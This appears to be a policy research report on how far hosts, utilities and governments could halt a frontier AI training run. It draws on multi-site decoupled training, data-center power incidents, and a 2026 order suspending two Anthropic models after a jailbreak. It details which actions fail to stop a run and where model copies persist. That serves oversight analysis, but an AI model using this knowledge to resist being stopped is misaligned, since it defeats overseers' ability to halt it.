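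The tests also model a deliberate stop imperfectly. The simulated failures were random, mostly affected a small part of the cluster, and ended when the chips came back. A host that wanted to stop a run would remove a quarter of the chips at once and keep them.

A host that shut down its entire site might also take out part of the coordinator. Google splits the coordinator into as many parts as there are learners and runs them on ordinary processors, which it treats as very reliable. The design depends on each part staying up when its learner fails. If each part runs in the same building as its learner, a full shutdown would stop both. The run would then probably have to restart from a checkpoint, with the coordinator set up for three sites instead of four. This would pause the run rather than end it, but for longer than the experiments suggest.

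Google owned all the chips and managed them with one system. Four rival hosts would have different hardware, different firewalls and separate staff, some of whom might not cooperate. The published experiments don't show how much of the apparent resilience would remain under those conditions.

### Frontier runs that spanned several sites

Google has been the most open about training across sites. It trained the first Gemini model at several sites, each with several clusters, according to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes that collects companies' statements. Each group of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model, and the groups synchronized within and between data centers. Google later used a similar setup for Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the sites used for Gemini 1.5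 and GPT-4.5 are not public.

The distances between sites were probably modest. In their paper on power swings, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia describe training jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, described three Google sites around Omaha about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It predicted that the four would form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

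Network suppliers now sell equipment for such links. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks that join AI clusters in different regions. In *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), WEKA advertises a system that joins two data centers over 83 kilometers of fiber, with 136 terabits per second of bandwidth and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. These are the vendor's figures, but the delay is plausible because light in fiber takes about 0.8 milliseconds to make the round trip.

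SpaceX had less success in Memphis. It planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three campuses working together, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two others more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Bloomberg also blamed aging network infrastructure. Distance alone was not the problem, since light crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

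Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports another explanation, from analysts at Mirae Asset Securities. Colossus 1 mixes about 150,000 H100 chips with 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s, and in synchronous training the fast chips wait for the slow ones. The analysts estimate that SpaceX's AI division used 11% of the chips' capacity, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Both explanations may be right. Either way, one owner with three campuses in the same area could not easily make them train together, so SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor.

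Decoupled DiLoCo addresses slow links and mismatched chips, but no frontier developer has publicly reported training a flagship model this way. The known frontier runs seem to have been synchronous, and each used data centers under one company's control. Google trained on its own chips, and OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud for GPT-4.5. In each case, a single host could have halted the run at every site, so these runs are poor evidence about a run in which each host controls only some of the sites.

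### What each party could stop in the four-site run

In the hypothetical run with a quarter of the chips at each site, the choice of algorithm changes what almost every action does.

| Action | Synchronous run | Decoupled run |
|---|---|---|
| One host switches off its machines | All sites stall until the developer regroups the other three | The other three keep training |
| A carrier cuts one site's links | All sites stall, as above | Three sites continue together, and the fourth may keep training alone |
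| Someone shuts down the coordinating software | All sites stall | Each site may keep training alone, and the copies drift apart |
| The developer cancels the job everywhere | The run ends | The run ends, except at any site the command cannot reach |

Cutting the network becomes a much weaker way to stop training. A site that needs 270 gigabits per second could probably buy that capacity from ordinary carriers if it lost its dedicated fiber, and a site that lost every link could still compute. In Google's design, a learner never waits for the coordinator and relies on it to signal when training is complete. An isolated learner would therefore keep training until its own software or a person noticed the lost connection, although its work would eventually be of little use to the other learners.

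The order of actions matters. If a government had carriers cut off Site D in the Gulf before ordering the developer to stop the run, the developer could no longer send a command to Site D, and only the local partner's staff could stop the machines there.

The coordinator is small and needs no AI chips, so the developer could restart it from a checkpoint on ordinary servers elsewhere. To shut it down, an outsider would first have to find out where it was, as with the shared service in Meta's elastic design.

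If a run at N equal sites loses k of them, the remaining work takes N / (N − k) times as long. Suppose that the four-site run should take 100 days and that hosts drop out at the end of day 40:

| Sites left | Speed | Days still needed | Share of planned computing done if the run ends on day 100 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 60 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | 85% |
| 2 | 50% | 120 | 70% |
| 1 | 25% | 240 | 55% |

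If one host drops out, the run takes 20 days longer. If the developer can't accept that delay, it can finish on time with 15% less computing, which would probably make the model only slightly worse. Even if three hosts drop out, the run would last a total of 280 days. That is close to the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest a frontier run can sensibly take, so a determined developer might continue with a single site.

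These figures also assume that the developer finds no replacement site. A new site would need copies of the model and the inner optimizer's stored state, which together are about three times the size of the model. For 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 12 terabytes, which would take about six minutes to send at 270 gigabits per second. Finding tens of thousands of spare chips would take far longer. Hosts that had agreed to stop a decoupled run would also need other hosts to refuse the developer's business, or the run could recover.

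### A copy of the model at every site

Training a model across several sites increases the number of places from which someone could resume the run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner holds all of the model's parameters and its own optimizer state, while the coordinator holds the master copy. Synchronous training with a full copy at each site has the same effect. The first Gemini model, for example, had a full copy in every group of 4,096 chips. A developer could split the model so that no site had all of it, but the sites would then have to exchange data many times within each training step, which is impractical over long distances.

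In Google's system, each learner and the coordinator save their own state to separate directories, using a procedure that makes the files consistent with each other. If a learner is down, the coordinator leaves it out of the checkpoint, and the learner copies a healthy one when the run resumes. The developer therefore doesn't need anything from the site that cut it off to resume the run.

If Site C drops out, its copy stops changing while sites A, B and D keep improving theirs, and the developer can resume from the latest version at any of those three. If all four hosts stop at once, each site has a nearly current copy, and the developer may have others stored elsewhere.

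Whoever resumes the run needs the training code, the data, the chips and the right passwords as well as the files. Most hosts lack at least the code and the data. Site C is the exception in this example because it belongs to a rival developer with its own researchers and training software. As a rival, it may have good reason both to stop the run and to want the model. The contract would presumably forbid it to access the model, and the developer can encrypt stored checkpoints. But the chips have to work on the decrypted parameters, so keeping the model secret during training depends on hardware features that prevent the host's staff from reading the memory.

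To end the run for good, a government would have to deal with all of these copies, including the one at Site D.

### Runs with no off switch

Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers confuse distributed training, in which one organization coordinates a run at several distant sites, with decentralized training, in which many contributors provide the computing power and nobody is in charge. They argue that the two have very different consequences, and give GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training and INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralized training. The four-site run would be distributed, even with four hosts, because one developer directs it.

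If a model is trained on a peer-to-peer network whose machines admit new members, check each other's work and combine results without a central server, a government has nobody to send a shutdown order to. People who build these systems call this the "no off-switch" problem. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't create the problem to the same degree, because running them at scale still takes specialized chips that mostly sit in large clusters. A peer-to-peer network could avoid the need for those clusters by pooling many small sources of computing. As of mid-2025, no training network was fully decentralized, though some startups had made it a goal.

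The same methods make it easier to split a run among cloud providers so that each one sees only a small job. They also weaken the argument that a government can find a frontier run by looking for one enormous data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this ability could erode within a decade. It also discusses the skeptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best.

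Mueller's argument is strong against any attempt to control every model, but much weaker for frontier runs. Kryś and colleagues emphasize that low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but not how many a run needs. They mention Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that had 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first pool of computers to exceed 10^18 operations per second. Running at that rate for 100 days without interruption, it would have performed fewer than 10^25 operations, and they caution that the figure doesn't translate directly to AI training. For now, anyone training at the frontier needs the data centers of a few large companies, and those can be found.

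In practice, the DiLoCo methods shift control from the hosts to the developer. A host can halt a synchronous run by disconnecting its machines, though perhaps only until the developer regroups, but a decoupled run continues without them. Hosts may not know which kind of run they are serving. A host that counts on being able to halt a multi-site run would need to ask the developer in advance how the run handles a lost site, or test it by disconnecting its machines for a few minutes.

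## What happened when data centers lost grid power

Cutting all power to the chips should stop a training run, whatever algorithm it uses, but cutting grid power may not, because engineers design data centers to keep running without the grid. Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Three times since 2024, dozens of them have disconnected from the grid within a minute or two, and there is no public evidence that their computers stopped.

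### The Northern Virginia events

The first event began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. All of the lost demand came from data centers, and their own protection systems, rather than the utility's equipment, had disconnected it. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data center connections at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 megawatts.

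The second event, on February 17, 2025, also followed a fault on a high-voltage line. It involved roughly 40 data centers, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026). PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts its size at about 1,500 megawatts as well.

The third event was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand left the grid, the most PJM has ever seen in an event of this kind. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows demand across PJM's territory falling from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in 65 seconds. Dominion Energy, the local utility, saw demand in its area fall by 22%. Dominion's preliminary finding is that a conductor pulled out of an overheated metal sleeve, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly.

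The grid's protection worked as intended in 2024 and 2026. Each time, breakers isolated the faulty line within a few hundredths of a second, and the rest of the network could still supply the data centers when they disconnected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers should not have disconnected and were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like".

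### From the fault to the generators

NERC interviewed data center owners after the 2024 event and found that the sites had responded in several ways. The most important sequence went like this:

1. A short circuit on the transmission line pulls down the voltage across the area. In July 2024 it fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, for 42 to 66 milliseconds at a time.
2. Inside each data center, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) notices the dip and instantly switches the servers to batteries. Some sites have large units that each serve 2 to 5 megawatts, and others have small ones in every rack.
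3. The utility's breakers automatically reconnect the line, in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again.
4. A control system in the data center counts the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power.
5. Generators start and take over from the batteries. The site stays on them until a person switches it back.

After a single voltage dip, the process usually ends at the second step, and the servers return to the grid almost immediately. But in 2024 the breakers kept trying to reconnect a line with a permanent fault, which caused six dips in 82 seconds. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

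Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries to supply power while a diesel engine starts. These systems also usually need a person to reconnect them to the grid.

In 2026, about 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened. This loss of demand raised the grid's voltage above its normal range, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. (The two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total, but all three are approximate.) Operators then had to reduce generation and bring the voltage down.

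### What the events show about stopping computation

Dominion reports that the customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. So the data centers' equipment determined when they left the grid and their staff decided when they returned, while the utility and the grid operator reacted. Losing grid power would not have stopped a computation at those sites in that half hour, and in 2024 a computation would have continued for hours without it.

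This evidence has some gaps. NERC and PJM measured electricity rather than computing, so a few servers may have crashed without anyone reporting it. The sites were probably mostly ordinary cloud data centers, which have more reason than training sites to pay for full backup. Nobody was deliberately withholding power, so the operators knew they could reconnect whenever they liked. Still, the events are a realistic test of the first minutes after a large site loses grid power without warning, and thousands of megawatts of equipment kept running.

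These incidents also show how an outside observer could wrongly conclude that a run had stopped. A meter on the utility's side of the connection would have shown demand falling to almost zero at sites where the chips were still working. An inspector would need a meter between the backup system and the servers, or a separate one on the generators.

The 2026 event is more reassuring about grid stability. Virginia lost considerably more than the 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts that the Texas grid operator worries about losing at once. According to PJM, there were no significant effects on reliability, and operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The Texas operator has reason to be more cautious because its grid is much smaller and mostly separate. In Virginia, an order to stop several large campuses at once would probably be safe for the grid, though the rise in voltage might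 push neighboring data centers onto their generators.

### How long the backup lasts

UPS batteries only have to last until the generators start, so they are small. They typically last a few minutes at full load, and the batteries in the Strasbourg fire described below lasted about 20 minutes.

Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Uptime Institute, whose standards many operators follow, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and some operators store enough for two days or more. A large diesel generator burns about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour, or 84,000 gallons in 12 hours and 336,000 in two days. To keep running after that, it would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day.

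An ordinary site can therefore survive a power cut for a day or two without a fuel delivery. In a longer cut, the authorities could also stop it by turning back fuel trucks at the gate, which is much easier than disabling several dozen generators. This method is slow, and the developer could use the delay to copy the latest checkpoint elsewhere and look for a new host. Two days is 2% of Epoch AI's 100-day example run.

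Pollution rules probably wouldn't do much to stop a disconnected site from running on its emergency generators. US federal air rules limit the hours an emergency generator may run for testing and other routine purposes, but set no limit in a real emergency, which includes losing utility power. If officials had the utility disconnect a site, its operator could argue that this was an emergency.

### The fire in Strasbourg

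In Strasbourg, France, people deliberately tried to remove all the power from a data center site. A fire broke out on March 10, 2021, in one of four working buildings owned by OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water until the electricity was off. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the report by France's industrial accident investigators, reconstructs the night:

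| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | A fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVHcloud's guard calls the fire service |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's electricity |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud's staff disable backup power in the burning building |
| 01:28 | They do the same in the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The local grid company cuts the supply remotely, at a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | There is still current in the burning building |
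| About 02:30 | The investigators judge the site electrically safe |
| 03:28 | There is no current left anywhere on the site |

The fire service's account is less favorable. *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022) summarizes press coverage of that account, which puts the disconnection at 03:28, with the inverters, part of the battery system, still live at that point. The investigators spoke to the grid company, so 01:50 is probably the better time for the loss of the outside supply. Either way, making the site safe took between one and a half and two and a half hours from the order.

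Several things caused the delay. The site had no master switch that was easy to reach during a fire. The grid company first said it could not work on the substation feeding the burning building because the customer owned it. By the time its crew arrived at 01:27, the fire was too close to the substation. The generators would have started automatically when the outside supply failed, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them first. After that, the batteries kept supplying power, and nobody at the scene knew exactly how long they would last.

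At Strasbourg, the owner, the fire service and the grid company all wanted the power off. A host that wanted to keep running would not have disabled its generators at 01:13, so the cut at 01:50 would have changed very little. But the fire itself caused much of the delay. On a normal day, willing staff could walk up to the switchgear and would probably need only minutes. A modern AI site can have dozens of generators, so staff there would have more to switch off unless the operator has linked the generators to a single control.

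The cut was also imprecise, as all four buildings lost power even though only one was burning at first. A fire wall had largely protected one of the other three, which was back in service eight days later.

The investigators concluded that a data center needs a way to disconnect itself without waiting for an outside company. OVH replied that it had invited fire services to visit all its sites, and that all of them had been inspected within four months of the fire. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* reports that the company has since added remote electrical cut-offs and separate energy rooms. These changes make it easier to shut down a site quickly, but the host still controls the shutdown.

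Many US data centers have an emergency power-off button by the server room door, because the national electrical code requires such a disconnect if the builder uses certain simplified wiring rules. The button cuts the batteries' output as well as the grid supply, so it is the closest thing in an ordinary building to a real off switch. Many operators design their wiring so that they don't need one, because an accidental press can shut down a whole room.

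### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, drones struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS customer notices quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off both the power supply and the generators at the first facility while it fought the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. According to the notices cited in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*, the strike was at about 4:30 p.m. local time, and AWS was still waiting at 9:41 p.m.

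This is the clearest public case of a government body cutting all power to a hyperscaler's data center, including backup, and deciding when it could restart. Although the reason was a fire, the case shows that local emergency crews could enter Site D, the Gulf site in the hypothetical four-site run, and switch off both its grid supply and its generators. The American developer and its government would have no part in that decision.

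AWS divides its data centers in each region into three "availability zones" with separate power, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. In the UAE, the strikes badly impaired two of the three. In Bahrain, a drone landed close to a facility and damaged one zone, whose power was still off more than a day later. AWS advised customers there to move to the other zones, which were mostly working. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an archive of the Bahrain notices, records the incident as lasting 50 days.

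Within a day and a half of the first strike, AWS's engineers were rewriting parts of the company's main storage service to run on the remaining equipment. A developer that loses two of its four sites would probably adapt its training software similarly.

The damage to data was more lasting. StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* relays a later AWS notice that the company could not restore anything customers had kept only in the first zone hit. Most customers had recovered from backups or copies in other regions. A developer would likewise lose any checkpoints kept only at a destroyed site.

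### Who can cut the power

| Who | What they can cut | Evidence of speed | What can keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility staff | Grid supply, generators and batteries | OVHcloud's staff disabled backup power in four buildings 30 minutes after the order | Nothing, if they know the procedure |
| Fire service | The same, but only in a fire or similar emergency | A UAE fire department shut off both the supply and the generators; AWS gave no time | Batteries, for minutes |
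| Utility | The grid supply | 52 minutes after the order in Strasbourg | Batteries, then generators, for a day or more |
| Grid operator | The grid supply, by instructing utilities | Minutes, in a planned power shortage | The same |
| Fuel or gas supplier | Deliveries to generators or turbines | No recorded case | Stored fuel, or batteries |
| Government | Nothing directly; it has to order one of the others to act | No recorded case for a computing job | Depends on who receives the order |

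The people nearest the machines can do more to stop them than the institutions with the most authority can do by themselves. A utility's staff can open a breaker remotely in seconds, so most of the 52 minutes in Strasbourg went to deciding where to cut. But the utility can only cut off grid power, and the site already has a plan for running without it.

### Texas's disconnection law and the federal emergency orders

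Texas has gone furthest in making data centers easy to disconnect. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that use 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator has to shed load to prevent a wider blackout. In an emergency, the grid operator can also tell large customers, after giving notice, to run their backup generators or use less power.

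The law will give utilities in Texas a tested way to disconnect each new campus without sending a crew. But they may use it only when electricity is short, not just to stop a training run. Customers can also keep working on their own power. The law encourages this because a data center running on its generators relieves the grid as much as one that has shut down.

The US Department of Energy took the same approach in January 2026, when a severe winter storm threatened the power supply. It issued orders under an emergency provision of the Federal Power Act that let grid operators in Texas, PJM's territory and part of the Carolinas call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The orders were meant to leave more electricity for homes while the data centers kept running. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

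These orders show that federal officials can act quickly on data centers' power during a shortage. If an official used the same orders against a training run, the result would be roughly what happened by accident in Virginia, where the site was off the grid but the chips kept working. According to the Brown white paper, no US official can quickly and lawfully cut the power to stop an AI system. Even if one could, an order to the utility wouldn't stop a system at a site with generators.

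New reliability rules will probably make accidental disconnections from the grid rarer. Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for data centers and similar users. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November. The first phase does not set minimum requirements for staying connected during a disturbance. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, and once they apply, data centers will have to stay connected through brief dips.

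The draft rules would also require companies that own or operate a computing site of at least 50 megawatts to register with NERC if the site connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. The draft definition explicitly includes AI training. This requirement may matter more here because it would give an official who needed to reach the operator of a large site an up-to-date list to start from. The list would not show whose jobs were running at each site, and it would leave out sites with no grid connection.

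### Training halls with less backup

How effectively a power cut stops a site depends on how much backup the owner built, and some owners of AI sites have chosen to build less. Microsoft calls its largest AI data centers Fairwater. In November 2025 it said the grid supply at its Atlanta Fairwater site was reliable enough that the GPUs didn't need on-site generators, UPS systems or duplicate power cables. It expected power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year.

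Leaving out backup generators makes sense for a data center built for training. An online shop loses sales every minute it is down, but measurements by Lablup and Meta suggest that a training run typically loses about an hour's work or less in an outage. Generators that prevent one or two such losses a year are hard to justify, and the building can be finished sooner without them.

At a site like this, the utility alone can force a hard stop. The GPUs would shut down within seconds or minutes, depending on how much energy the site's other equipment stores. Microsoft uses on-site energy storage in Atlanta to smooth power swings from training, and that might keep the chips running briefly. The data storage and network equipment probably has its own backup power, so the saved checkpoints should survive.

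A voltage dip like those in Virginia in 2024 might stop the run by accident. Those dips lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and a typical server power supply can cover a gap of only about 10 to 20 milliseconds. But Microsoft may have protected the GPUs in some other way, and it has a strong financial interest in keeping them running.

Other owners generate their own power instead. At these sites, the company that runs the gas pipeline can cut off the fuel, but the utility has no control unless it also supplies the gas. These sites normally store very little gas, so closing the valve would stop the turbines within minutes unless they can switch to liquid fuel. The chips would then run until the site's batteries were drained. Batteries of the kind that utilities use can carry a load for hours, much longer than a UPS.

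### Cutting power to the four-site run

At the hypothetical run's four sites, a power cut would need different people and take different amounts of time.

Site A, in Virginia, has grid power and emergency generators. If the utility disconnected the site and nobody disabled the generators, training would continue for a day or two, or longer with fuel deliveries. The hyperscaler's staff could end it in minutes by disabling the generators, then opening the main breakers, then disconnecting the batteries. If they opened the main breakers first, the generators would start.

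Site B, in Texas, runs on its own gas turbines. If it has no grid connection, SB 6's disconnection equipment would be irrelevant. The host's staff could shut down the turbines, or the pipeline company could close the valve, but no Texas law clearly lets an official order either of them to do so because of what the site's computers are doing.

Site C belongs to a rival developer, which may well have saved money on backup power for the same reasons as Microsoft. If so, a utility could stop it more easily than any other site. Outsiders could check, because dozens of diesel generators beside a building are visible in satellite images and normally require an air permit that the public can read.

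Site D, in the Gulf, depends on the local partner's staff and the local emergency services, who can cut everything.

If the utilities acted alone and only Site C lacked backup power, the run would lose a quarter of its chips. The developer would regroup the other three sites and continue, and the power cut at Site A would have warned it that someone was trying to stop the run.

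## Cases where a provider or government cut off access

A company that controls the software on a set of machines can stop a customer's work without cutting the power. Several cloud companies have cut customers off this way, and in June 2026 the US government forced a frontier developer to withdraw two of its models. These cases concern finished models or ordinary cloud services rather than training runs, but they are the best evidence of how quickly companies act on decisions to cut off access.

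### June 12, 2026, hour by hour

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while a small group of vetted organizations got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer. Researchers at Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

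The timeline below combines their account with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and copies of company status notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and on Pingoru.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
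| Friday, 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

Accounts of Friday morning differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a national security threat. The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. with both models still online.

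Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could switch off individual models, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic kept the models online past an informal deadline, then obeyed a formal order in under five hours while publicly disagreeing with it. It probably complied because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic also had a lot to lose from a long dispute because it had confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

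### What the clouds and resellers did

Anthropic could not cut off all access to Fable 5 by itself. Customers could use the model through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, or through Bedrock, which AWS runs (AWS, 2026). At launch, AWS offered the model on Bedrock from its data centers in Virginia and Stockholm. Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock, and AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic posted its own. Neither notice gives the exact time when requests stopped working.

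The order bound Anthropic, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request, which also covered the Swedish data centers. Nobody has reported any involvement by a Swedish authority.

Amazon could presumably have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock as soon as its researchers became worried, but it told Anthropic and then the government instead. A host with doubts about a customer's model may well prefer to leave the decision to someone else, particularly when it holds a stake worth billions in that customer.

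Companies that offered the model through their own services had less to do. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day. Netlify, a web hosting company whose gateway passes requests on to AI models, did not need to switch anything off, because requests to Fable 5 were already failing when it reported the problem early on Saturday. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the problem as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model came back. A status page is therefore poor evidence that a service has stopped or restarted.

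Companies often use a model indirectly, through coding tools or software that automatically picks the latest version. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to search for these indirect connections. Anthropic could enforce the order without finding them, because they all relied on copies of the model on machines that Anthropic or one of a few cloud providers controlled.

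### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it immediately needs a license for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

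Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first is a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, though Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals. The second is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick did not mention hacking or Amazon's report, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

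The main dispute is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). That would probably cover a foreign engineer who works directly with the model's weights, but an ordinary user never sees the weights or the code. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

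The government's best reply may be that selling access could gradually give the technology away through distillation, in which a foreign lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this probably would not persuade a court, because the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from one.

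*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, in which some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

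Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lieu and Obernolte, who both signed the letter, later sponsored the two rival House bills on frontier AI.

No judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on June 23 to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order was legally doubtful, but it had its full effect for 18 days because the company that received it complied.

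The legal argument would be stronger in one respect for a model in training, because Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and a run that keeps a full copy of the model at Site D, in the Gulf, constantly sends weights abroad. An order requiring a license for that transfer could force the developer to stop using Site D. It could also keep foreign engineers away from the model at the other three sites. But it would give the government no obvious way to stop American staff from training at American sites.

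### How access came back

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26, it allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock that day.

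Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier in the meantime. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry standard.

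Whether the original flaw justified these measures is disputed. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including its Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Others can check this claim, and many outside security experts sided with Anthropic, but the government has not published its evidence.

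Anthropic withdrew the models in less than five hours, but the government took 18 days to let them return. One reason for the delay may be that nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a fix. The House members had asked for the criteria and the name of the decision-maker. An official who stopped a training run without settling both could easily leave it idle for weeks.

The order did not prevent Anthropic from training models such as the new classifier, though Axios reported that losing access disrupted the work of the company's many foreign-born employees.

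### Earlier cut-offs by cloud companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. AWS had spent several weeks sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, it told Parler that it would suspend the account at the end of the next day, and it did. Parler sued, but on January 21 a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore service, finding that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate immediately after a breach.

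Parler's chief executive had expected the site to be offline for about a week. It was offline for five weeks, partly because other suppliers had also dropped the company, and it returned on a small hosting company called SkySilk. AWS had promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which are much easier to replace than AI chips.

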